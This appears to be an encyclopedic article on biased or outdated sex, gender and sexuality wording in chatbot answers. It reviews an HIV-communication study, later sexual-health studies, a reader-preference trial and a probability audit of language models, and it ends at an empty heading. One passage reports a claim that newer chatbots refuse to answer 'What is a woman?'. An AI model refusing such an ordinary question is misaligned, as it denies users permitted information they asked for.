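# Biased and outdated language about sex, gender and sexuality in chatbot answers

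## Sex, gender and how a chatbot chooses its words

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT write about bodies, partners and identity when people ask about pregnancy, contraception or a test result. Some critics object that the answers base a person's gender on their anatomy, or contain terms that the people described have since rejected. Others think the wording favors one side of a political argument.

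In June 2023, De Vito, Colpani and colleagues put 130 questions about HIV to ChatGPT 4 for *Assessing ChatGPT’s Potential in HIV Prevention Communication* (2024). Most of the medical content was accurate, but the answers repeatedly equated having a vagina with being a woman and having a penis with being a man. The reviewers objected that this leaves out many transgender and non-binary people. A reader who takes "woman" to mean an adult of the female sex would see no mistake.

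### What the words mean, and to whom

The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), which an expert panel wrote at the request of the US National Institutes of Health, provides a consensus set of definitions. *Sex* is a classification by bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. These traits usually all correspond to a single sex, but an estimated 1.7 percent of people have an intersex trait, meaning that theirs do not. *Gender identity* is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. A *transgender* person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth, and a *cisgender* person has one that matches it. *Non-binary* people have a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. The panel counts them as transgender, but notes that not everyone who fits that definition uses the word.

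*Sexual orientation* is separate from all of these. It covers attraction, behaviour and the label people give themselves, which do not always match. For example, the panel mentions a man who is attracted to other men but has sex only with women.

Not everyone accepts these definitions. Greenfield, Higley and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative systematic review of the implications of desexed language*, define sex by reproductive role. They describe a male as producing, or being on a developmental path to produce, small mobile sex cells, and a female as producing, or being on a path to produce, large ones. They add that gender identity has no single accepted meaning, that its definitions are often circular, and that some people say they don't have one. In January 2025 the White House ordered the US executive branch to treat sex as an unchangeable classification that excludes gender identity.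 Three months later the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex, as the House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* explains.

In health writing, the dispute is about which noun to use. Inclusive wording avoids assumptions about the reader's gender or partners, though style guides differ on how to do this. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidelines, suggests writing "offer hormonal treatment if there is endometriosis", without the words "to women".

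Gribble, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication About Pregnancy, Birth, Lactation, Breastfeeding and Newborn Care*, oppose this kind of rewriting. They point out that "woman" now has two meanings, an adult of the female sex and an adult with the gender identity of a woman, and they want health texts to keep the older one. One of their reasons is that someone with little schooling, or reading in a second language, may not realise that "a person with a cervix" refers to her. Pezaro, Pendleton and colleagues (2024), in *Gender‐inclusive language in midwifery and perinatal services*, reply that sexed wording perpetuates the idea that only women get pregnant, and that this idea does harm.

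Their main example is Sam, a 32-year-old trans man who came to a hospital with abdominal pain and a positive home pregnancy test. He told staff that he was trans, but they did not recognise that he was in labour. Several hours later a doctor found that the umbilical cord had slipped down ahead of the baby, who died. Pezaro and colleagues blame rigid classification by gender. Greenfield and colleagues discuss the same case and blame a wrong sex marker in the records and staff who did not understand that transgender men are female. Both explanations imply that staff needed to know which organs Sam had. The case does not seem to settle whether a leaflet should say "women" or "people".

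There is little direct evidence on that question. Greenfield and colleagues searched for interview-based studies published from 2010 to 2024 and found six, with 80 participants in total. The transgender participants generally welcomed wording such as "pregnant people", though some preferred separate materials to changing the wording for everyone. Only 13 participants were women who were not transgender, all in one study about breastfeeding, and most of them disliked the new terms. None of the six studies tested how well people with limited English or low literacy understood the wording. This is too little evidence to say which style is better for the general public.

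Official practice is mixed too. In September 2025, the UK health department replied to a parliamentary petition, *Require the use of sexed language in government-funded health communications*. It backed plain language that reflects sex but left health services free to write "women and trans men".

### From training text to answer

A chatbot is a language model, a program trained to predict text, which its makers have trained further to converse. It builds an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, without a fixed list of approved words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. For example, after "Doctors recommend cervical screening for", the next word might be "women", "people" or "anyone".

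The first influence on that choice is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. If "women" is the usual word on pages about cervical screening, the model gives it most of the probability. The pages come from sources with different outlooks. Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, lists feminist blogs, health websites, corporate diversity statements, tabloids and men's-rights threads on Reddit among them. The date of the text also matters. At the time of the HIV test, ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, and usage was changing quickly in those years. By a count that Greenfield and colleagues cite, "pregnant people" became 14 times as common on Google Scholar between 2018 and 2023, and "birthing people" 52 times. These phrases would have been much rarer in the training text of a model with an early cutoff.

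Next, in post-training, developers train the model on sample answers, on ratings of its own answers and on written rules, which shifts the probabilities towards the wording they want. Hafner argues that this shift is shallow, and that the model keeps the stereotypes from pretraining but learns not to express them. Hafner's example is the question "What is a woman?" Early models answered it with misogynistic clichés, while newer ones, Hafner wrote in June 2025, refuse to answer it. That is probably not true of every chatbot, but it illustrates how much post-training can change what a user sees.

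A company can also place instructions that the user never sees, called the system prompt, before the conversation. The model predicts its answer from both the system prompt and the conversation. A line telling it not to guess the user's gender would make "people" more likely in the screening example. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) lists prompts of this kind among the usual remedies for bias, along with rebalancing the training text and changing the training procedure.

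The model also bases its predictions on the user's question, so a question about "women" will probably get an answer about "women". De Vito and colleagues could not check this, because almost all their questions already used neutral terms. Stating an identity can also change the content of the answer. According to *HIV Stigma Exists*, ChatGPT 4.0 added local organisations to its HIV advice when the prompt concerned an Alaska Native person.

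In the last step, a chatbot usually sharpens or flattens the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then picks the next token at random in proportion to the results. Each probability is raised to the power of one divided by the temperature, and all are then rescaled to total one. In an invented example, "women" has a probability of 80 percent and "people" has 20 percent. At a temperature of 1 these figures don't change, and one answer in five uses "people". At 0.5 the split becomes about 94 to 6, and at 2 it is about 67 to 33. As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always "women". Hafner and colleagues note that users typically see only the likeliest wording at low temperature, while at higher settings the variety shows up across many conversations.

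A screenshot of one bad answer shows only one of the answers the chatbot could have given to that question. Readers also can't tell from it whether a biased or outdated word came from old training text, a hidden instruction or the way the person phrased the question.

### Three complaints that need different evidence

Critics tend to call everything they dislike in these answers bias. It helps to separate the complaints, because evidence that would prove one is often irrelevant to another.

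Some answers are clinically wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI's limited understanding of gender puts health equity at risk* gives the hypothetical example of a model that rigidly ties "woman" to "uterus". Such a model could give a transgender woman irrelevant or harmful advice, and could misjudge the needs of a cisgender woman who has had a hysterectomy. Whether the advice is wrong depends on anatomy and medical evidence, not on the reader's politics.

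An answer can also be medically sound and still contain a word that offends or excludes. The HIV answers that treated everyone with a vagina as a woman are an example if judged by an inclusive style guide, but they contain no fault under the usage that Gribble and colleagues defend. Anyone who reports that a word excludes people therefore has to name the style guide or group of readers on which that judgment is based.

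One-sided framing of a political dispute is another kind of problem. In *What Is a Woman?*, the conservative US outlet the Daily Wire asked ChatGPT whether transgender women should compete in women's sports. The outlet complained that the chatbot presented exclusion as possible "discrimination" and a threat to mental health, but conceded that it had attempted some nuance. A medical textbook or style guide can't settle such a complaint, because it depends on which positions a fair answer would include and how much space each should get, and people on the two sides will disagree about that.

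Replacing "women" with "people" can introduce factual errors. About one woman in ten has endometriosis, a condition that almost never occurs in males. Gribble and colleagues found a health text that gave the figure as 1 in 10 "people", which roughly doubles the rate. They also report that Australia's health department replaced "women" with "people" throughout a COVID-19 document. The figures on disease severity came from a comparison of pregnant women with other women, so the revised sentence about severity was false. A chatbot that replaces words mechanically would make the same mistake.

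### Outdated since when, and by whose standard?

When critics call a chatbot's vocabulary outdated, as they often do, the criticism means little without a date and a standard. The history of one psychiatric diagnosis illustrates this. The relevant manuals are the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). The American Psychiatric Association's *Gender Dysphoria Diagnosis* and Crocq's *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* (2022) trace the changes.

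| Year | Manual | Main term | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | DSM-III | transsexualism | first appearance in the DSM |
| 1990 | ICD-10 | transsexualism | the WHO adopts the diagnosis |
| 1994 | DSM-IV | gender identity disorder | new name, meant to reduce stigma |
| 2013 | DSM-5 | gender dysphoria | the diagnosis now centres on distress |
| 2019, in effect from 2022 | ICD-11 | gender incongruence | listed under sexual health; distress not required |

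The American Psychiatric Association adopted "gender identity disorder" as the considerate term, then dropped it nineteen years later, after advocates and some psychiatrists had objected that it treated an identity as an illness. The Diversity Style Guide's *gender dysphoria* entry now describes the old label as outdated. A chatbot is wrong to give it as the current DSM diagnosis but right to use it when summarising a medical record from 2005, because the criteria changed along with the name and modernising the term would introduce an error. The two current manuals also define slightly different conditions, since a person without significant distress can meet the ICD-11 definition but not the DSM-5 one.

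The revisions continued after 2013. The blog Crossdreamers (2022) noted that the 2022 text revision of DSM-5 replaced "natal male" with "individual assigned male at birth" and "desired gender" with "experienced gender".

The people a term describes may not agree about it either. Before ICD-11 appeared, researchers asked transgender people in two countries whether the ICD-10 term "gender identity disorder" should change. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* reports that 64.6 percent of 319 respondents in the UK agreed, compared with 48.8 percent of 207 in the Netherlands. Most of the rest were neutral. New terms also don't keep a stable meaning for long. *What Is Gender Dysphoria?*, a review of 387 articles, found "gender dysphoria" used to mean a diagnosis, a feeling of distress and a kind of person. Training text that includes such articles gives a model the recommended phrase in all three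 senses.

Crocq warns against reading old words in their present-day sense. In 1910 the Berlin physician Magnus Hirschfeld, a supporter of sexual minorities, used "transvestites" for a group that included people most writers would now call transgender. Two standards with the same aim can also conflict. The reviewers in the HIV test marked "HIV infection" as an error because their guide, from a US health institute, recommends "HIV transmission" instead. *Trends in HIV Terminology*, which also gives advice on avoiding stigma, uses "HIV infection" in one of its recommendations.

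## Wording in answers about HIV and sexual health

De Vito and colleagues studied whether ChatGPT 4 could teach the general public about preventing HIV. They assessed whether its answers were accurate and complete, and separately whether the language excluded or stigmatised anyone. The study is now out of date because OpenAI has replaced that model several times, but it examined individual words more closely than newer studies of sexual health answers do.

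### The test of June 2023

The team consisted of 15 doctors, six people who were living with HIV or active in HIV organisations, and three experts in gender and queer studies. Three of the doctors, who were still in specialist training, wrote the 130 questions, drawing on HIV forums, established health websites and their own counselling experience.

Panels of four professors of infectious diseases and two community members scored the medical content. They rated accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (entirely correct), and the median score was 5.5. The lowest was a 3, given to one answer about catching HIV while using condoms. They rated completeness from 1 to 3, and 99 of the 130 answers got full marks.

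The three gender and queer studies experts scored the wording from 1 to 3. A 1 meant that an answer was openly exclusionary, offensive or stigmatising, a 2 that it contained incorrect terms which might exclude or stigmatise people, and a 3 that its language was fully inclusive and free of stigma. Seventy-three answers scored 2, 57 scored 3 and none scored 1. The scores varied considerably by topic.

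| Topic | Answers | Fully inclusive wording | Entirely correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 20 | 8 (40%) | 1 (5%) |
| Behaviour that raises the risk | 54 | 24 (44%) | 24 (44%) |
| Pregnancy | 8 | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
| Testing | 12 | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) |
| Prophylaxis (drugs that prevent HIV) | 36 | 22 (61%) | 25 (69%) |

Answers about testing probably did badly because "HIV-positive", one of the terms the experts marked down, is hard to avoid when explaining a test result. Answers about prophylaxis may have done well because much of the writing on it is recent. Daily pills to prevent HIV only came into use in the 2010s, when many health organisations were already changing their vocabulary. These explanations are guesses, and the percentages are rough because there were only 12 answers on testing and 8 on pregnancy.

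Recurring faults included the term "HIV infection" and inferring gender from genitals. Other researchers have since measured the latter in the word probabilities of language models. The experts also marked down "HIV-positive", for which their guide recommends "people living with HIV". In answers about anal sex, ChatGPT used "top" and "bottom" for the insertive and receptive partners. The experts objected that these words belong mainly to gay men's vocabulary and so suggest that only gay men have anal sex. Although a gay man might find the words natural, a woman asking about her own risk might conclude that the advice is for someone else.

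These faults are not equally serious, but the scale penalized them equally. An answer scored 2 whether it had one minor problem or several. This rule also puts long answers at a disadvantage. If, for example, each sentence independently had a 5 percent chance of containing a discouraged term, an answer of ten sentences would have a 40 percent chance of scoring 2, and an answer of twenty sentences would have a 64 percent chance, although the writing would be no worse. The figure of 73 out of 130 therefore counts answers with at least one flaw and is a poor measure of how bad they were.

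The article counts only 130 ratings of wording, so the experts also seem to have agreed on one score per answer. This means nobody can check how often they differed, which is one of several statistical uncertainties in these figures.

The questions also limit the findings. Almost all of them already used neutral terms, and none came from the perspective of, say, a trans woman or a gay man. People who use blunter or older words may get different, possibly worse, answers. Each question was also direct and had no follow-up. The study did not compare ChatGPT with doctors or counsellors, which would have been useful because many clinicians say "HIV-positive" too.

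### The guide behind the scores

The experts relied on a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a government body that funds HIV research. NIAID wrote the guide in February 2020, originally for its own staff. De Vito and colleagues used the March 2020 edition.

NIAID's revised *HIV Language Guide* (2024) went out for comment to community groups attached to the institute's research networks. It applies mainly to English speakers in the United States. The guide still lists "HIV infection" among the key terms to avoid, along with "HIV-positive" when it labels people. The stated reason for avoiding "infection" is that it makes a person sound contagious, threatening or unclean.

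But NIAID accepts "HIV infection" where a writer needs to describe the biological process. This exception matters for chatbots because many of the questions they get are about that process. The recommended "HIV transmission" is often a poor substitute because it means the passing of the virus from one person to another. Changing "the first weeks after HIV infection" to "the first weeks after HIV transmission" shifts attention from the patient's body to the event. "Acquisition", another suggested alternative, is closer but less familiar. An answer whose only fault was "HIV infection" in the biological sense would deserve a 3 under the 2024 edition.

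The researchers used the phrase themselves in the question that drew the least accurate answer, "Is it possible to get HIV infection using condoms?" ChatGPT would have lost a point if it had repeated that wording in its answer.

NIAID also warns that there may be no universal "right" answer, and advises writers to treat people as they wish to be treated. Researchers can ask the community concerned, but a chatbot usually has no information about the user beyond the question, so the best it can do is use wording that few people mind and change it if the user objects.

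POZ, a US magazine about HIV, reported that the guide was offline within five days of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Collins (2025), in *Trump bans travel for US government scientists*, listed the web page and the PDF as links whose content had gone. Around the same time, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) officials told reporters that "pregnant people" was among the terms flagged for removal from agency pages, according to ABC News' *Multiple health agency websites on HIV, contraception taken down*.

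Some of the deletions removed medical information as well as vocabulary. KFF's *The Trump Administration Executive Order on Gender Continues to Reverberate* reports that detailed information on antiretroviral drugs for transgender people was removed from the US health department's HIV treatment guidelines in March or April 2025. A developer who told a chatbot to follow official US usage would therefore have got quite different results in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 ratings measure agreement with a standard that the US government has since taken off its websites, although HIV organisations still use it.

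### Correct facts and missing context

De Vito and colleagues also raised a problem that checking answers against a list of terms would not detect. When they asked about kissing, ChatGPT answered that the risk of HIV was extremely low or non-existent, then described hypothetical ways it could be transmitted. They accept that this was scientifically accurate, but object that ChatGPT failed to emphasise the flat statement "HIV is not transmitted through kissing", which they say has been central to the fight against stigma for four decades, as a political stance as well as a fact.

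The complaint is understandable because a frightened reader will probably remember the exceptions better than the reassurance. But someone who asks about a risk may want to hear about the exceptions. A chatbot that left them out to protect a message would give critics good reason to say that it put politics before evidence. The complaint is mainly about emphasis, so a plain "no" followed by the rare exceptions might have resolved it.

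People whose HIV treatment keeps the virus at undetectable levels do not pass it on through sex. NIAID calls qualifiers such as "almost no risk" inaccurate as well as stigmatising, so a chatbot that adds them out of caution gives wrong medical information.

The authors also found the answers too impersonal. They thought ChatGPT followed a conventional script, with little attention to pleasure, choice and the many influences on sexual behaviour. Few answers used peer education, in which people from an affected group teach each other. A chatbot could tell users where to find such a group, though it can't be a peer itself.

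The article has less information about training data. De Vito and colleagues mention the model's knowledge cutoff and a small experiment in which Hirani and colleagues asked ChatGPT for words associated with women and with men. The lists included "housewife" and "maid" for women, and "doctor" and "CEO" for men. De Vito and colleagues take this as a sign that biases in web text carry over into the model, but they did not examine any training text, so this is only a plausible explanation for the faults they found.

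They also worried about people relying on ChatGPT alone. Only 51 of the 130 answers recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Koh and colleagues, whom they cite, found that ChatGPT always recommended this, but Koh's questions were asked from the perspective of people living with HIV, who need regular care. Someone who asks about kissing doesn't necessarily need a doctor, so 51 may not be too few.

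The article's case for human counselling is stronger. In an earlier comparison, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians 78.6 percent of the time and found them more empathetic. De Vito and colleagues reply that counselling involves more than exchanging information, because a counsellor also notices how the patient reacts. This applies to wording too, since a counsellor can see that a word has hurt someone and stop using it, whereas a chatbot user has to point it out.

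### Newer chatbots

The closest thing to an update is *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 30 English questions about sexually transmitted infections, twice each. Two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases scored the 180 answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including "destigmatization", meaning language that is non-judgemental, culturally sensitive and puts the person before the disease.

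The median score for tone was 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4 for the other two models. An analysis of all the individual ratings together put DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.38 points and Kimi K2.6 0.32 points above GPT-5.4. Both differences are statistically significant, but a user might not notice a third of a point. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the least accurate of the three.

Longer answers tended to score better on destigmatising language, with a correlation of 0.41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that avoiding blame and explaining that a condition is common take extra words. Under the 2023 rule, by contrast, every extra sentence was another chance to lose a point, so the two scales would probably rank some answers differently even if the raters agreed about every word.

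Nobody from the affected communities took part in the scoring, and the authors call their measure exploratory. One of their questions was about "the warning signs of HIV infection", which suggests they were not following NIAID's list. They used the models through the developers' programming interfaces and gave them a short instruction to be accurate, comprehensive and safe. The consumer apps have their own hidden instructions, so their wording may differ.

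*Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* (Christiansen, Eriksson and Fagerström, 2026) reports four conversations from early 2025, one each with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Copilot and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Christiansen, a gay man and specialist nurse, posed as a 53-year-old gay man with prostate cancer who was worried about sex after treatment. The researchers checked whether the chatbots avoided assuming that he was heterosexual, used gender-neutral words for partners and discussed sex between men when he asked about it.

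All four chatbots did. Claude explained that receptive anal sex can usually resume four to six weeks after surgery, and that erection problems may affect the insertive partner more. ChatGPT brought up casual sex, so it did not assume that every patient has a steady partner. Gemini and Copilot were more distant in tone, and ChatGPT was friendlier. The errors were more ordinary, such as when chatbots confused Sweden with Swedish Hospital Services in the United States in some links to support groups.

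This is encouraging for a patient who says he is gay, but we can learn little from it about patients who don't, because the opening message had already given the chatbots the patient's gender and orientation. Christiansen and colleagues did not use formal scores or repeat the conversations, so they could not tell whether a second attempt would have gone as well.

A different fault appeared in answers about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. In February 2025, researchers posed as 22-year-old men and women to question ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a paid health chatbot (Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*). They found no wrong figures, but all four chatbots used "gender" when explaining who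 should get the vaccine, where the researchers considered "sex" more precise. Docus, for example, wrote that the recommendations now include "both genders".

People on either side of the wording dispute could object to that phrase. Defenders of sexed language dislike replacing a biological category with one of identity, and "both" leaves out non-binary people. The practical harm is small here because the vaccine is for males and females alike. But eligibility for cervical screening depends on having a cervix, so the same confusion in an answer about screening could mislead someone about whether they are eligible.

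These results don't establish that chatbots have improved since 2023. None of the three newer studies reused the 130 questions or the three-point scale, and a 4 out of 5 from two clinicians can't be converted into a 2 or 3 from gender scholars. Openly offensive language was already absent in 2023, and the newer studies do not report any either. By early 2025 the leading chatbots could talk about sex between men in practical detail.

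The fault that mattered most in 2023, inferring gender from anatomy, is also the hardest to trace. Zhang and colleagues did not score assumptions about gender separately, Christiansen and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a man, and Laily and colleagues gave the user's sex at the start of each conversation. None of these designs could show whether chatbots still make this inference when they haven't been told the user's gender. To find out, someone would have to put the old questions to current models and have raters score the old and new answers together without knowing which are which.

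### Do readers want inclusive wording?

All these scores come from researchers and clinicians. The interview studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed included few women who were not transgender, so those studies don't show how ordinary readers would react. Boskey, Kant and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the Relationship Between People’s Explicit and Implicit Preferences*, tried to find out with a randomised trial. The trial compared what people say they want with what they choose when nobody has pointed out the difference.

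In late December 2024, the researchers recruited 454 US adults online, all recorded as female at birth. Each participant read two versions of a leaflet on polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal condition, and then two versions of a leaflet on birth control. One version of each leaflet used sexed wording, such as "women" and "female hormones", and the other used inclusive wording, such as "people" and "estrogen and progestin". The two versions were otherwise identical, apart from one redundant illustration. Half of the participants saw the inclusive version first.

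The edits were fairly careful. "Almost 1 out of 10 women" became almost 1 out of 10 "people who have ovaries", which keeps the statistic about right. Using just "people" would have repeated the error that Gribble and colleagues criticised in the endometriosis figure.

After each pair, participants said which version they preferred, if either. The researchers explained the purpose of the study only at the end, and then asked what kind of wording people liked in health information. Of the 454 participants, 184 wanted it always to be sexed and 41 wanted it always to be inclusive. Another 131 had no preference, and the rest leaned toward one or the other. Yet 262 said they had not noticed the inclusive wording until the researchers told them about it.

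Even among the 184 who always wanted sexed wording, only 45 chose the sexed leaflet in the first pair and 69 in the second. The 41 who always wanted inclusive wording were more likely to choose the matching leaflet, with 20 doing so in the first pair and 24 in the second. On a scale where the largest possible gap between two leaflets is 20 points, they rated the inclusive leaflet 1.4 points higher in the first pair and 1.7 in the second. Those who always wanted sexed wording rated the sexed leaflet only 0.6 and 0.2 points higher.

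For many readers, the principle seems to matter more than the wording. Some participants justified their choice with differences that did not exist, such as a better layout or more complete information. Boskey and colleagues conclude that inclusive health material is broadly acceptable and that health services should consider adopting it everywhere.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. The 139 people who wanted sexed wording but did not choose it in the first pair include everyone who saw no difference, so they did not necessarily like the alternative. Nearly half of the 184 also said they had noticed the inclusive wording before the explanation. More of them picked the sexed version in the second pair than in the first, perhaps because they had started to look for it. Someone who uses a chatbot every week has many more chances to notice the wording. A person who objects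 to inclusive wording on principle might also reasonably dislike the idea that it is fine as long as nobody points it out.

The trial also doesn't settle whether inclusive phrases confuse people who read with difficulty. Participants rated how easy each leaflet was to understand, but the researchers didn't test their comprehension, and only four of the 454 had not finished high school. The researchers deliberately recruited people with a range of political views and sexual orientations, so 39 percent of the sample was LGBTQ+ and the overall percentages don't represent the US population. The leaflets weren't about HIV, and the trial didn't examine whether people with the virus mind the term "HIV-positive".

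A leaflet has to use the same words for every reader, but a chatbot can write "women" to someone who calls herself a woman and "people with ovaries" to someone who has asked for that term. Boskey and colleagues did not test adapting the wording to each reader, but they plan to try a compromise for printed text, "women and other people with ovaries". They expect most readers to accept it, and a small minority at both ends of the political spectrum to dislike it more than either wording tested so far.

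## How models link anatomy to gender

De Vito and colleagues saw that ChatGPT inferred gender from genitals in its answers. Hafner and colleagues looked for the same inference in the probabilities a language model uses to pick its next word. They gave 16 models the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and measured how likely each model was to continue with "a man", "a woman" or one of five other gender terms.

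Their standard comes from gender studies, chiefly from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that language helps create the gender categories it seems only to describe. They want a model to keep gender separate from sex, treat words for all gender identities as meaningful, and attach no harmful stereotypes to any of them. They use "folk understanding" for the view that everybody is either a man or a woman, for life and because of their body. Readers who define "man" and "woman" by sex would reject the separation of gender from sex.

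### Seventy sentences and 47 nouns

The ten sex traits form five pairs: male and female, penis and vagina, prostate and uterus, testosterone and estrogen, and XY and XX chromosomes. The seven gender terms are "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", which some Indigenous people in North America use. Combining every trait with every term makes 70 sentences for each model.

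The researchers also tested whether a model treats the rarer terms as words for people. They drew 50 random nouns of 9 to 13 letters, removed "bartender", "instructor" and "creationist", and measured how probable the other 47, such as "windscreen", "courthouse" and "pepperoni", were in the same position. If "genderfluid" falls below the median noun, the model is less likely to end the sentence with it than with a typical random word.

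Many terms consist of several tokens, and the probability of the whole term is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In an invented example, a model splits "nonbinary" into "non", "bi" and "nary" and gives them probabilities of 1 percent, 50 percent and 90 percent. The whole word then has a probability of 0.45 percent.

To compare two probabilities, Hafner and colleagues used the log probability ratio, which is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second:

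log P(A) − log P(B)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "a man" a probability of 0.02 after "The person who has testosterone is" and 0.002 after "The person who has estrogen is". The natural logarithms are about −3.9 and −6.2, so the ratio is about 2.3. A positive value means that testosterone makes "a man" more likely, and zero would mean that the hormone makes no difference. (The researchers subtract the male sentence from the female one, so their charts would show this as −2.3.)

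Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00002 would also give 2.3. This is convenient because the real probabilities are often tiny, sometimes below one in a trillion. But it also means a large ratio can describe two endings that hardly any user would see.

### What the 16 models predicted

In all ten contexts, the largest Llama model and Mixtral gave the highest probability to "a man" after the male traits and "a woman" after the female ones. The largest GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models did so in most contexts. None of the 16 models ever ranked any of the other five terms first. *Gender Trouble in Word Embeddings*, an earlier audit of Google's model BERT, also found that the model represented sex and gender as binary.

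The comparison across pairs of traits is the most convincing part of the study. A male trait usually made "a man" more likely than its female counterpart did, and the reverse held for "a woman". Both patterns were more consistent in larger models. Each subtraction compares the same words, so neither their length nor their rarity can explain the difference. The other five terms showed no clear pattern. In Mixtral, for example, estrogen made them more likely than testosterone did, but results varied among the larger models.

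The largest T5 model ranked all five of the other terms below the median random noun in every context. Mixtral consistently ranked "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" below it. Hafner and colleagues suggest that some models may not have learned that such words refer to people.

Another possible explanation is tokenization. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so terms that a model splits into several tokens tend to get lower probabilities. "Apartment" and "marketing", both among the 47 nouns, are common enough that a model may store each as a single token, while "genderfluid" probably takes several. Picking nouns with a similar number of letters reduces this problem but does not remove it. Comparing each gender term with nouns that have the same number of tokens would have been fairer.

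A low probability also doesn't prove that a model failed to learn what a word means. Hardly anybody writes "The person who has a prostate is genderfluid", so a model could give that sentence a low probability and still define "genderfluid" correctly, but the researchers did not ask for definitions.

### Does the link grow with size?

Hafner and colleagues also gave each model an overall score for how strongly it favors the usual matches. The score rose from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, and larger models tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models fall in exactly the same order on both.

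| Family | Developer | Models | Parameters | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 4 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 2017 |
| RoBERTa | Facebook AI | 2 | 125 to 355 million | about 2019 |
| T5 | Google | 4 | 60.5 million to 2.85 billion | about 2019 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI | 2 | 7.25 to 46.7 billion | about 2023 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 4 | 1.24 to 70.6 billion | 2023 |

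But the biggest models are also the newest, and the models come from different companies with different training text. Comparing models within a family removes most of these differences. In all five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest, although scores did not rise with every increase in size. This is some evidence that size affects the score, but two of the families contain only two models.

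The score has a more basic problem. The printed formula adds the logarithms of the probabilities for the ten usual matches, subtracts those for the other 60 combinations, and divides the result by seven. A model with no preference, which gave each of the seven terms a probability of one seventh in every context, should score zero, but this formula gives it about 13.9 because it subtracts 60 negative numbers and adds only ten. A model that ranks the usual match first in all ten contexts, as Mixtral did, could not score below 13.9. Mixtral's reported score is 3.22, so the researchers must have calculated something else.

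This is unclear because the appendix has no other formula, and the record for Hafner and colleagues' December 2024 preprint includes a PDF but no code. One caption also refers to six gender terms and 60 prompts per model, but the methods section lists seven terms.

The score may have been calculated by averaging each group before subtracting. A model with no preference among the terms would then score zero, but the score would still reflect how common each phrase is, as well as any link between anatomy and gender. For example, a model that ignores anatomy completely and always gives "a man" and "a woman" 0.01 each and the other five terms 0.001 each would score about 1.9, because "a man" and "a woman" are more common phrases. Some of the rise with size could therefore come from larger models being better at predicting which phrases are common. A corrected formula may well rank the models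 in the same order, but 3.22 is not a reliable measure of the strength of the link between anatomy and gender.

The wording of the test is another weak point. Everyone's body makes some testosterone, so "the person who has testosterone" literally describes almost anybody, and people and models have to infer what the writer meant. Another context begins "The person who is male is", which many English speakers would complete with "a man" by definition. The researchers used one phrasing per trait, and a slightly different sentence might have given different results. They argue that even small differences are meaningful because a model returns the same probabilities every time, but this shows only that the measurement is repeatable.

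Finally, all 16 are openly available pretrained models with knowledge cutoffs in 2023 or earlier. The results describe the kind of model that chatbots of that period were built on, so they can't show what a 2026 chatbot writes after post-training and with a system prompt.

### Illness words

In a second test, the researchers reversed the sentence. They completed "The person who is transgender has" with each of 110 conditions, 40 mental and 70 physical, and compared each condition's probability with its probability after "The person who is a man has".

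The transgender and non-binary terms generally raised the probability of mental illnesses more than the probability of physical ones. "A woman" did the same in the largest GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. For each of the five largest models, the paper lists the three conditions whose probability each term raised most. Body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, is on eight of those 30 lists. Perhaps the models associate it with gender dysphoria, which has a similar name and was not among the 110 conditions.

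Some of the links are noise. In GPT-2, "transgender" made "coronavirus" less likely, but the model's training data ends in 2017, so this can't reflect anything about COVID-19. The pattern was also less uniform than the paper's word "consistently" suggests. In the largest Llama model, the difference between mental and physical conditions was statistically significant for only two of the six terms.

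Hafner and colleagues worry about the serious harm of diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician puts a physical symptom down to a patient's mental health, but they did not test any model on a patient with symptoms. They also left a comparison with medical knowledge outside the paper's scope. The probabilities alone are not enough to tell which conditions may be more common among transgender people and which may appear because so much of the writing about transgender people comes from psychiatry.

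### The objection that the models are right

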